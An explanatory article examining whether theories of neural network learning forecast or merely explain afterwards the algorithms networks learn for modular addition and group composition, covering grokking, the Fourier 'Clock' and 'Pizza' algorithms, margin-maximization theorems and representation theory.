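# Which theories forecast the algorithm a neural network learns, and which explain it afterwards

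## What it means to forecast a learned algorithm

A neural network learns a task by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, until its outputs match the right answers on a set of training examples. The examples don't determine how the network computes those answers, because many procedures give the same answers on any finite set of examples, and a network with more weights than it needs can carry out many of them. The procedure that a trained network's weights carry out is its learned algorithm, or mechanism.

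Researchers can sometimes work out a network's algorithm after training by taking the network apart. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (October 2026), Wang, Yao and colleagues call this the reverse question of which circuit, or working part, a trained network implements. They contrast it with the forward question of why training on the given data should produce that circuit. A theory of learning ought to answer the forward question, ideally before anyone has looked inside the network. Wang and colleagues argue that earlier work had not fully answered it even for modular addition, the small arithmetic task used as the standard test case. They point out that training won't necessarily find a solution just because the network can represent it.

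### Modular addition and grokking

Modular addition means computing a + b and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. On a clock, where p = 12, three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. The task is convenient because there are only p² pairs of inputs, so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on all the others. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 4 comes between 3 and 5.

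A person would probably add the two numbers and subtract p if the total was p or more. A network could do the same, or it could treat the numbers as angles and add rotations. It could also store the training pairs in a lookup table, which would give correct answers on those pairs and guesses on all others. The first two methods give the same answer for every pair, so checking even all p² of a network's answers cannot show which of the two it uses.

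Interest in the task grew quickly after *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) described training small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on tables of arithmetic operations. On division modulo 97, with half of the pairs used for training, a network got nearly all its training pairs right within 1,000 optimization steps but needed close to a million to do as well on the rest. The paper named this effect grokking, meaning generalization to unseen examples long after the network has fitted its training data. Since the training answers are right both before and after, the network must have changed how it computes them.

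Most explanations of that change involve weight decay, a penalty during training that pushes the size of the weights down. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) add α/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the error that training minimizes, where the constant α sets the strength of the penalty. A network that already gets every training example right can still lower its error by making its output scores larger, which usually takes larger weights. Those larger weights increase the penalty, and training settles where the two effects balance. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the number of examples a network needed, compared with most other changes they tried. But it isn't always necessary, since their million-step run used none.

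### The Fourier algorithm

Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition, and saw the numbers arranged in a circle. That was January 2022, and the algorithm that uses the circle was still unknown. The first public account of it came on 15 August 2022, when Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, described on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, how they had reverse-engineered a small transformer. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, followed in January 2023 with a fuller version. For dating later theories the August post is the one that counts: anyone who derived the same structure after it could have known the answer. (Even the post may not mark the very first discovery. In a footnote Nanda mentions a friend who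 had come up with the algorithm independently.)

The network was a one-layer transformer with p = 113, trained with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It fitted those pairs quickly and generalized to the rest after around 10,000 passes through the training data. Its weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) consisted largely of Fourier features, meaning that they varied as sines and cosines of the input number, each at a specific frequency. For a frequency k, the algorithm gives every number n the angle 2πkn/p, which spreads the p numbers around a circle. It then runs as follows.

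1. Look up the cosine and sine of the angles that belong to a and b.
2. Multiply and combine them with the school identities cos(A+B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A+B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. This adds the two angles.
3. Give each candidate answer c the score cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), which is largest when c is the right remainder.
4. Add up the scores from several frequencies and pick the candidate with the highest total.

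There is no separate step for taking the remainder. Cosines repeat after a full turn, so it comes for free.

Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, and the remainder is 1. With k = 1, neighbouring numbers sit 51.4° apart, so 3 lies at 154.3° and 5 at 257.1°. The angles add to 411.4°, which is one full turn plus 51.4°, and 51.4° is where 1 sits. The scores for all seven candidates, at each of the three distinct frequencies, come out like this:

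| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| k = 3 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Each frequency alone gives its highest score to c = 1, but some wrong answers score almost as high. With p = 113 and k = 1, the nearest wrong answers score only about 0.0015 below the right one. Summing over the frequencies widens this gap, because the waves reinforce each other at the right answer and cancel elsewhere.

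Nanda and colleagues found that their network relied on five of the 56 available frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A weighted sum of the five cosine scores accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. A regular pattern in the weights might not affect the outputs, so interventions provide stronger evidence. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the error substantially. Deleting everything except the five lowered the error by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise.

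Nanda and Lieberum report that which frequencies the network uses, and how many, vary with the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Each of the 56 frequencies gives its own solution, and the solutions lie far apart in the space of possible weights. So the forecast "the network will learn the Fourier algorithm" covers a family of solutions, and a more specific forecast would have to use the starting weights. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) could help with such a forecast. It proves that in a simplified two-layer network, frequencies compete inside each neuron, and the one that starts out largest and best aligned wins.

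### Four things to forecast

A theory of learning can be about the function a network computes on unseen inputs, the features in its weights and activations, the algorithm that uses those features, or the course of training (how long each stage lasts and what triggers the next). Success on one of these doesn't carry over to the others, though people often speak as though it does.

Forecasting perfect accuracy on unseen pairs specifies the function a network will learn, but not its features or its algorithm. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) constructs a network that gets every pair right although its weights aren't concentrated on particular frequencies. Even knowing the features may not be enough to identify the algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes trained networks that arrange the numbers in the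 same kind of circle but combine them by different procedures, so a theorist who correctly predicted the circles could still be wrong about the algorithm.

Much of an algorithm's structure can be in place while the network still computes the wrong function. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examines networks trained on modular addition with so many false labels that they get only 0.40% of answers right. Idealized networks built from the phases of the trained networks' waves (how far each wave is shifted along the number line) reached 95.8% accuracy. A test of outputs alone would have missed this structure. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that was already present, which may go a little far. The idealized networks use clean waves that the trained ones lack, so the experiment shows that the phases carry the right information, but not that the trained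 networks were running the algorithm.

Forecasting the course of training is another separate task. Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could measure how far the network depended on its five frequencies at each point in training. The network memorized answers until about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), gradually formed the Fourier circuit until epoch 9,400, and then went through a cleanup in which weight decay removed the memorized answers. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only during the cleanup, well after the circuit had formed. But the measurement requires the list of frequencies that the finished network uses, so nobody can take it until training is over. Nanda and colleagues say they have no way to predict when the jump will come, even though they had about as complete a description of the algorithm as anyone has of any trained network.

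### Forecast, accommodation and use-novelty

A forecast is a claim about what training will produce, made before anyone has inspected the relevant networks or run the relevant experiment. For example, Varma and colleagues reasoned that a network that had already grokked would return to poor accuracy on unseen inputs if it continued training on a small enough dataset. As far as they knew, nobody had reported this before they ran the experiment and observed it. Their forecast concerned the course of training and the resulting accuracy, so it would have been equally correct if the network had been doing schoolbook addition.

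Accommodation means using a theory to derive a result that is already known. In November 2023, fifteen months after the Alignment Forum post, Morwani and colleagues proved that in a certain kind of two-layer network, the solutions with the largest margin use a single frequency per neuron. (The margin is the gap between the score of the right answer and the highest score of a wrong one, on the training example where that gap is smallest.) They present the theorem as an explanation of what Nanda and colleagues had observed, and that explanation may well be correct. The only trouble with accommodation is that a theorist who knows the result can try different assumptions until one set produces it, and readers see only the set that worked.

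Dates alone are too blunt an instrument, however. A theorist may know a fact and make no use of it. Philosophers of science call a result use-novel for a theory if nobody used it in building the theory or in setting its free choices, even if it was already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives the stock example, the drift in Mercury's orbit: astronomers knew of it before Einstein's theory of relativity accounted for it, but on Elie Zahar's telling Einstein did not use it in constructing the theory. (Whether any of these distinctions should affect how much a theory gains from its evidence is a matter of long dispute.)

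Wang and colleagues in effect claim use-novelty for their account of modular addition. They start from simple statistics of the training data, counting how often each second number occurs with each answer for a given first number x. When the data include every pair, the table of these counts is a shift by x places. All such shifts have the same eigenvectors (patterns that a shift only multiplies by a constant), which are the Fourier waves, so the frequencies come from the data. They say the analysis by He and colleagues instead presupposes that Fourier waves are relevant, because it breaks the weights into these waves at the outset.

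This seems fair for the waves themselves, but it is harder to judge for the rest of the set-up. Wang and colleagues chose a two-layer network, small starting weights and a particular approximation to the training process four years after the answer became public. They also claim to have derived the frequency for a different operation, XOR, and then observed it in experiments, which is closer to a forecast.

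### Five questions

Labeling a theory is easier than checking the label, so it helps to ask the same questions about every theory. What did people already know? What could the theorist still adjust? What exactly did the theorist claim, and about which of the four targets? What result would have refuted the claim? What was the actual result?

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) is a good test case because the answers are mixed. Liu and colleagues studied ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9 in a toy network that gives each number a learned vector, adds the two vectors, and passes the sum to a decoder that outputs the answer. Suppose the training set contains both 2 + 5 and 3 + 4. If the decoder never maps different vectors to the same answer, the vectors for 2 and 5 must have the same sum as the vectors for 3 and 4. Enough matching sums like this force all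 ten vectors onto an evenly spaced line, and the network then adds unseen pairs correctly too. Liu and colleagues calculated how often a random training set contains enough of these matches, and from this put the threshold for generalizing at about 40% of all pairs.

Power and colleagues had already shown that the time to generalize grows steeply as the training set shrinks, which suggested that a threshold existed but didn't give its value for this toy network. The theory derives the threshold from a system of linear equations, with no constant to fit to the training runs, although the ideal decoder is a substantial assumption. It predicted the features (the line) and the amount of data required, but not the algorithm, because it leaves out how the decoder works. Networks that formed the line from far fewer pairs, or failed to form it from far more, would have refuted the prediction. In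 the experiments, the transition fell at about 40%, but the calculated speed of learning matched the real networks only in its general trend. The calculation and the training runs appeared in the same paper, so an outsider cannot check which came first.

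## Margin maximization and Fourier features in modular addition

Morwani and colleagues try to explain why training produces sines and cosines when many other weights would give the same answers. They derive these features from the general claim that weight decay favors solutions with a large margin. That claim dates from 2018 and 2019, so a theorist could have derived the features before anyone knew that networks learn them. The derivation came afterwards, which makes it a good case for asking how valuable a derivation is when the result is already known.

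### From weight decay to the largest margin

Doubling a network's weights enlarges its margin without changing any of its answers. Morwani and colleagues therefore use the normalized margin, rescaling the weights to a total size of 1 before measuring the gap on the worst training example. A network does well on this measure if it separates right answers from wrong ones using little weight.

A theorem that Colin Wei and colleagues published in 2019 connects the maximum margin to training. It applies to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by a number c multiplies every score by a fixed power of c. Suppose training minimizes the sum of cross-entropy (a measure of error that keeps falling as the right answer pulls further ahead) and a penalty of λ times a power of the weight size. As λ shrinks towards zero, the normalized margin of the weights that minimize this sum approaches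 the largest possible value. Roughly, a small penalty allows large scores, and once scores are large, nearly all the remaining error comes from the examples where the right answer has the narrowest lead.

This statement describes the lowest point of the training objective, but it doesn't show that gradient descent, which moves downhill in small steps, ends up there.

Morwani and colleagues analyze a network simpler than a transformer, with one layer of hidden neurons. Each neuron has three lists of p weights, u, v and w. For the pair (a, b), the neuron computes (u_a + v_b)², multiplies it by w_c, and adds the result to the score of each candidate c. Every score is thus a sum of products of three weights, so doubling all the weights makes the scores eight times as large.

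### How the proof works

Maximizing the margin directly is awkward because changing the weights can change which training pair has the smallest margin. Morwani and colleagues instead look for a certificate pair (θ*, q*) that satisfies two conditions. Here θ* is a set of weights and q* is a probability distribution over the training pairs.

1. Under q*, no network of size 1 has a higher average margin than θ*.
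2. For θ*, no other distribution gives a lower average margin than q* does.

By condition 2, the average margin of θ* under q* equals its margin on its worst pair. Any other network's margin on its worst pair is at most its own average under q*, which by condition 1 is at most the average for θ*. So no network has a larger margin on its worst pair than θ* does. All pairs play the same role in modular addition, so the natural guess for q* is the uniform distribution. Condition 2 then requires only that θ* have the same margin on every pair.

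The search is still over whole networks, and the next step reduces it to single neurons. With only two possible answers, the margin would be one score minus the other, and since each score is a sum over neurons, the margin would be too. With p answers, the margin is no longer a sum over neurons, because all the neurons together determine which wrong answer scores highest. Morwani and colleagues replace the highest wrong score with a weighted average of the wrong scores (equally weighted, for this task) and call the result the class-weighted margin. An average can't exceed a maximum, so the class-weighted margin is never smaller than the real one, and the two are equal when all the wrong answers have the same score.

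That leaves a problem about one neuron. Any list of p weights is a sum of waves. Write û(j) for the strength and phase of frequency j in the list u, and likewise for v and w. The neuron's average class-weighted margin is then

2/((p − 1)p²) × Σ û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j), summed over every j except 0.

Each term multiplies three strengths at the same frequency, while the limit on size applies to the sum of all the squared strengths, so spreading weight over several frequencies reduces the margin. A neuron that splits its squared weight evenly between two frequencies gets 2 × (1/2)^(3/2), or about 71%, of the margin it would get from one. The best neurons use a single frequency, and the phases of their three waves satisfy φ_u + φ_v = φ_w.

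A whole network needs more than one frequency because the wrong answers have to tie. In the earlier example with p = 7, suppose the network has a fixed total amplitude to divide among cosine waves of different frequencies. If it all goes to one frequency, the right answer leads the best wrong answer by 0.38. An even split between two frequencies raises the lead to 0.80. The wrong answers tie only with all three frequencies, where an even split raises the lead to 1.17.

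Once Morwani and colleagues have one network that satisfies the conditions, they can show that every network with the maximum margin consists of the same kind of single-frequency neurons and has the same margin on every pair.

### The theorem and its experiments

The full result applies to a prime p greater than 2 and a network with quadratic activations (the squaring step), at least 4(p − 1) neurons, and all p² pairs as training data. The size of the network's weights is their L2,3 norm, which is the cube root of the sum of the cubed lengths of each neuron's list of weights. Every network that maximizes the margin has one frequency per neuron, and each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies appears in at least one neuron. The maximum margin is exactly √(2/27) / (√p (p − 1)). A companion theorem gives a similar result for some other operations, such as composing permutations of up to five objects.

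Morwani and colleagues ran their experiments with p = 71 and 500 neurons, more than the 280 the theorem needs. A quadratic network with an L2,3 penalty behaved as the theorem requires. Almost all of each neuron's input weight was at one frequency, the neurons covered the frequencies about evenly, and the margin approached the calculated maximum. The researchers also trained a network with an ordinary L2 penalty on the squared weights and ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero and are far more common in practice. The theorem doesn't cover that case, but the results were similar. The strongest frequency typically held about 90% of a neuron's power, and all the frequencies appeared again.

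Later experiments on two-layer networks are consistent with this. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that, after training on every input pair, the neurons each have a single frequency and are spread uniformly over the available frequencies.

Morwani and colleagues construct a rival solution that favors no frequency and works as a lookup table. It uses two neurons for each pair (a, b), and their outputs cancel on every other input. The weights are spikes, which contain all frequencies equally. From the formulas, its margin at p = 71 is at best about a sixth of the maximum. Morwani and colleagues say that training doesn't reach such solutions because the margin is lower, but their experiment is a weak test of this because the lookup table needs 2p² neurons, which is 10,082 at p = 71, and the trained networks had 500.

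The same method gives a theorem for sparse parity, where the input is a string of n values, each +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of k of them, which the network has to identify. If the activation raises its input to the power k, the network has at least 2^(k−1) neurons, and the norm is L2,k+1, then every maximum-margin network ignores the irrelevant inputs and gives the relevant ones weights of equal magnitude. A network of 40 neurons that had to find 4 relevant inputs among 10 showed these properties and approached the calculated margin. The equal magnitudes are the more informative part of the result, since a good solution ignores the irrelevant inputs almost by definition. The set-up helps a good deal, though, because raising a sum to the fourth power directly produces products of four inputs, and the theorist needs to know k to choose the activation.

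### Gromov's solution came first

Ten months before the margin theorem, Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights for nearly the same network by hand. In his solution a neuron with frequency k has input weights cos(2πka/p + φ₁) and cos(2πkb/p + φ₂), and output weights cos(2πkc/p + φ₃). Squaring the sum of the two input waves produces waves in 2a, 2b, a − b and a + b. Multiplying by the output wave then gives several terms, one of which is

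cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃).

Gromov chooses the phases at random, except that φ₃ must equal φ₁ + φ₂. This removes the phase from the term above in every neuron, so those terms add up to a spike at the right answer. The other terms keep their random phases and largely cancel when there are many neurons. The margin theorem has the same phase condition, and Morwani and colleagues acknowledge that the network in their proof is a special case of Gromov's scheme.

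Gromov found numerically that the same weights also work with ReLU and other activations, though with more neurons, but he had no proof. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proved it for ReLU, showing that the probability of a correct answer tends to 1 as the width grows. Gromov's construction extends to any task of the form f(a) + g(b) mod p. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extended it to multiplication and to sums of many terms, and found similar weights in trained networks. Gromov had no way to predict which functions a network could learn. His network never exceeded 1% accuracy on unseen cases of a³ + ab² + b, even with 90% of the data used for training.

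His training runs are hard for the margin account to explain. He used plain gradient descent with no weight decay, and squared error instead of cross-entropy. Squared error sets a fixed target for each score and penalises overshooting it, so it doesn't favour an ever larger margin, and Wei's theorem doesn't apply. The networks still learned periodic features, with φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero. Favouring a large margin may be enough to produce Fourier features, but something else can produce them too.

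### How much the theorem predicted

By date, the theorem is an accommodation, because it came after both the findings of Nanda and colleagues and a solution with every frequency that Gromov published in January 2023. Gromov cites the Alignment Forum post, so he already knew the Fourier algorithm. Whether the result is use-novel depends on what Morwani and colleagues were free to choose.

The margin principle came from earlier work on classification in general and was not chosen to fit modular addition. The derivation also has no numerical constant to adjust. The uniform distribution follows from the symmetry of the task, and the width of 4(p − 1) follows from the construction, which needs eight neurons per frequency.

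The activation and the norm are more questionable. Squaring u_a + v_b yields the product of u_a and v_b, which the Fourier algorithm needs. The ReLU experiment reduces this worry, because the features came out much the same without squaring. Morwani and colleagues say in an appendix that they matched the norm's exponent to the network's power of three because this lets them combine neurons in any proportion. They chose it for the proof, and there is no sign that they chose it to get the known features. The choice still affects the conclusion, because under an ordinary L2 penalty, one large quadratic neuron produces more output than two small ones with the same total squared weight, which favors fewer and larger neurons. The theorem doesn't establish how many frequencies would then remain.

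The prediction that each neuron uses a single frequency looks largely use-novel. That is less certain for the prediction that every frequency appears, because it depends on the choice of norm and was already in Gromov's work. The only new quantity is the exact value of the maximum margin, which the quadratic network approached. The proof also doesn't show whether the theorists tried other general principles first.

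*Alternating Gradient Flows* (June 2025), which studies the order in which frequencies appear, still called it an open problem to explain precisely why Fourier features emerge. That seems right, because the margin theorem identifies the best endpoint but doesn't explain how training gets there.

### Too few frequencies

For p = 113, a maximum-margin network needs all 56 frequencies, but the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed relied on five. If each of those five has weight 1, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores 2.59, a lead of 0.48 per unit of total cosine amplitude. Using all 56 equally would give a lead of 1.01 per unit, so by the theorem's measure the transformer's solution has less than half the maximum margin.

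Trained networks often use only a few frequencies. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found six to eight in recurrent networks, which read their inputs one after another, whether 30% or 70% of the pairs were used for training. Longer training doesn't obviously add frequencies either. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) analyzes five key frequencies in a publicly released transformer at epoch 40,000.

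None of this refutes the theorem, which doesn't cover transformers or recurrent networks. Morwani and colleagues nevertheless offer it as an explanation of what Nanda and colleagues saw in a transformer. It explains why a neuron in that transformer would use only one frequency, but its prediction for the number of frequencies is badly wrong.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) makes it fairly clear which design choices affect how many frequencies a network learns. A network with one hidden layer that receives each number as a separate input learns all the frequencies, as the theorem requires. If the network first converts each number into a learned vector (an embedding), or has a second hidden layer, it learns only a handful. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

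A proof shows that, with n possible answers, a number of randomly chosen frequencies proportional to log n is usually enough to give the right answer a comfortable lead. For n = 113, the formula gives four random frequencies at least an even chance of a lead of 0.4 over every wrong answer. In the accompanying experiments, the number of frequencies in trained networks grew roughly as log n. This fits the proof well, but the proof establishes only that this many frequencies are enough, and doesn't explain why training stops there when more would give a larger margin.

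Margin theory might still explain a small set of frequencies if the problem is how it measures the size of the weights. Suppose each frequency has its own share of the squared weights, and its output grows as that share to the power 3/2, as it would if an embedding added one more layer of weights to a ReLU network. Splitting the weights over m frequencies then divides the lead by √m. The lead becomes 0.48/√5, or about 0.22, for the five frequencies above and 1.01/√56, or about 0.13, for all 56, so margin maximization would favor the smaller set. This is a rough calculation, not a theorem, but it suggests that the "all frequencies" result may come more from the L2,3 norm than from margin maximization itself.

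The learning rule also affects how many frequencies a network relies on. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared networks trained on addition modulo 31, where 15 frequencies are available. Networks trained with Adam, a standard version of gradient descent, needed an average of 6.7 frequencies to recover 95% of their accuracy, while those trained with another rule, DFC, needed 9.3. A theory that compares only the possible endpoints of training has no obvious way to explain this difference.

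### The Clock and the Pizza

Networks vary in how many frequencies they use, but also in how they use them. In June 2023, five months before the margin theorem, Zhong and colleagues reported that networks with the same circular features could combine them in different ways. They use the name "Clock" for the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found, because it adds two angles. Adding angles requires multiplication, which a transformer can do with attention, the component that sets how much each input contributes based on the inputs themselves. Zhong and colleagues trained one network with ordinary attention and another with attention fixed at a constant, both on addition modulo 59.

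The network with constant attention could not do that kind of multiplication, and Zhong and colleagues argue that it instead used an algorithm they call the Pizza.

1. Place a and b on a circle, as the Clock does.
2. Take the midpoint between them. For all pairs with the same remainder, the midpoints lie on one line through the center.
3. Work out which line the midpoint is on. This needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

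The Clock gives candidate c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). The Pizza multiplies this by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, so its score also depends on how far apart the inputs are. With p = 7 and k = 1 again, the sums 4 + 4, 0 + 1, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all have remainder 1. The Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 each time, while the Pizza gives it 1.00, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22.

When two inputs lie directly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint falls at the center, where all the lines cross, and gives the Pizza algorithm no information about the sum. Using several circles helps, because inputs that are opposite on one may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4%.

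The evidence for two algorithms comes mainly from outputs and gradients. Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network and found that the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. They also measured how similarly the scores respond to small changes in each of the two inputs. The Pizza formula implies a symmetric response, and the similarity was 99% with constant attention and 33% with ordinary attention.

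They then mixed the two kinds of attention in varying proportions. As the share of real attention increased, the learned algorithm tended to change from the Pizza to the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. In wider networks, this boundary occurred at a higher share of real attention. Zhong and colleagues' explanation is that extra width strengthens the linear layers more than it strengthens attention.

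Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles, compared with between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain the algorithms these networks used.

No theory seems to have predicted the Pizza algorithm before it was found. Zhong and colleagues argue that networks without a ready means of multiplying should prefer it, and their experiments support this, but the argument appears in the paper that reports the discovery. The margin theorem came later and offers little help in choosing between the Pizza and the Clock. If anything, it wrongly counts against the Pizza in networks with constant attention, because a maximum-margin network has the same margin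 on every input pair, while the Pizza network's scores fall as the inputs move apart.

### One algorithm or two?

Two later papers dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. McCracken and colleagues propose that both are versions of one procedure, modeled on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that a number's remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine its remainder after division by 91. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the candidates to an evenly spaced set, and only one candidate belongs to both sets.

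A prime modulus has no such factors, so McCracken and colleagues use approximate sets. Each set contains candidates that lie close together when the numbers are rearranged around a circle according to a neuron's frequency. A ReLU neuron is active on one of these sets, and several frequencies together identify the answer. McCracken and colleagues tested this description by replacing neurons with fitted sine waves across many architectures and training settings. The networks kept their accuracy in a large share of cases.

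They report that they first expected networks to use the exact theorem when the modulus has factors, and early results seemed to support this. They then found that networks also used frequencies unrelated to any factor, and that the neurons using them behaved like the rest, so they broadened the hypothesis. The final version is therefore an accommodation of results they had already seen. It also covers both the Clock and the Pizza, so it can't be used to forecast which of them a given network will learn.

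*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) poses a more direct challenge. The paper models each first-layer neuron's input as one wave in a plus one wave in b, which earlier work had found to fit well, and proves that the geometry depends on the phases of these waves. If the two phases are always equal, the neurons of one frequency together encode a flat disc, which is the Pizza's sum of two points. If the phases are independent, they encode a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps the positions of a and b separate. Neither case can produce the Clock's circle.

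Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues checked this on the models that Zhong and colleagues released. In both the Clock model and the Pizza model, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the inputs to the neurons of one frequency, as expected for a disc. Neurons in both models were most active when a and b were close together, a pattern that was supposed to identify the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

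This is good evidence that the two networks have more in common than Zhong and colleagues thought, particularly in the first layer, but the measured differences in outputs and gradients remain. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same algorithm. Zhong and colleagues say they identify the Pizza by the pattern of its outputs, not by the circuit that computes them, whereas Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compare the geometry inside the network. A forecast that a transformer will learn the Clock could therefore pass one test and fail the other on the same weights.

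## Representation theory and networks that compose group elements

Modular addition belongs to a large family of tasks, so an explanation of how networks solve it might also work for tasks that nobody has studied yet. To try this, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda generalized the Fourier algorithm to any finite group in *A Toy Model of Universality* (February 2023), and reported finding the generalized algorithm in trained networks. Other researchers then examined the same kind of network and disagreed about what it was doing.

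### Groups, representations and characters

A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into another. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity) must leave any element it is combined with unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The numbers 0 to p − 1 form a group under modular addition. So do the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, a group called S5. In S5, ab means doing b and then a, and the order usually matters. The network is given a and b and must output ab.

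A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each group element a, so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). In S3, the group of six rearrangements of three objects, each rearrangement has a 3 × 3 permutation matrix, with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. All six matrices leave the vector (1, 1, 1) unchanged. Removing that direction leaves 2 × 2 matrices, which are the rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle. This smaller representation is irreducible, meaning it doesn't split further.

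S3 has two other irreducible representations, both of which assign a single number to each element. The trivial representation assigns 1 to every element. The sign representation assigns +1 to rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number.

The character of an element, written χ, is the trace of its matrix (the sum of the diagonal entries). The trace of a permutation matrix counts the objects that stay in place, and removing the unchanged direction lowers the count by one. The characters of S3 are:

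| Representation | Identity | Three swaps | Two three-way cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Two-dimensional | 2 | 0 | −1 |

No element has a larger character than the identity, so one way to find ab is to score each candidate answer c by χ(abc⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. If c is the right answer, abc⁻¹ is the identity and the score is as large as possible. With the two-dimensional representation, the right answer scores 2, the three candidates that differ from it by a swap score 0, and the other two score −1. Adding the sign character changes these scores to 3, −1 and 0, so the right answer's lead grows from 2 to 3.

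### From Fourier waves to any finite group

The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues propose has three steps.

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Give each candidate c the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which equals χ(abc⁻¹).

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), twice the score in the Fourier algorithm. Each frequency k is a separate irreducible representation. A network can use several representations at once and add up their scores, just as it can with several frequencies.

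Chughtai and colleagues don't state whether anyone wrote the algorithm down before inspecting a network trained on S5. Their acknowledgements suggest that the idea came early. The project began with a conversation with Joe Benton and Sam Marks at a party, and Chughtai and colleagues credit Marks with the core of the algorithm, which Nanda later completed. This is weak evidence, because someone may already have looked at the weights by then. The algorithm may therefore have been a forecast for S5, but nobody outside the project can check. It is plainly an accommodation for modular addition, because its inventors set out to generalize a known result.

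### The test on S5

S5 has seven irreducible representations, with matrices of size 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The most important here are the sign representation and the standard representation. The standard representation consists of the 4 × 4 matrices left after removing the direction that all the permutation matrices leave unchanged. Multiplying these matrices by the sign gives the other four-dimensional representation, the standard-sign.

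Chughtai and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs. If the network runs their algorithm, its output scores should be sums of characters, which can be checked from the outputs alone. The characters of the sign and standard representations together explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Replacing the network's scores with scores built from only these two characters lowered the error on unseen pairs by 70%.

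This test is easier to pass than it looks, because a lookup table that uses no representation theory can also produce scores that are an exact sum of characters. It only has to give every right answer one score and every wrong answer another, lower score. But that sum would need all six non-trivial characters, and the sign and the standard would explain only 14% of the variance. The result is informative because two characters were nearly enough for the network.

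The 84.8% was also the highest figure among the four seeds that Chughtai and colleagues report for this type of network on S5. In the other three, the characters of all the representations in use explained between 39% and 60% of the variance. On addition modulo 113, the same measure was above 92% in every run. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the shortfall on S5 to ReLU neurons, which can only approximate multiplication and so add unwanted terms to the scores. This may be right, but it was proposed after the fact, and the original prediction left at least 40% of the variance unexplained in three of the four networks.

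The input weights gave further support, since almost all their variation belonged to the sign and standard representations. Of the 128 neurons, 7 encoded the sign representation, 119 encoded the standard representation, and 2 never became active. The researchers could recover the matrices ρ(ab) almost exactly from the neurons' activations, and deleting the standard part of ρ(ab) raised the error from near zero to 7.55, worse than random guessing. This is good evidence that the network computes ρ(ab) and depends on it, but weaker evidence that it does so by multiplying matrices.

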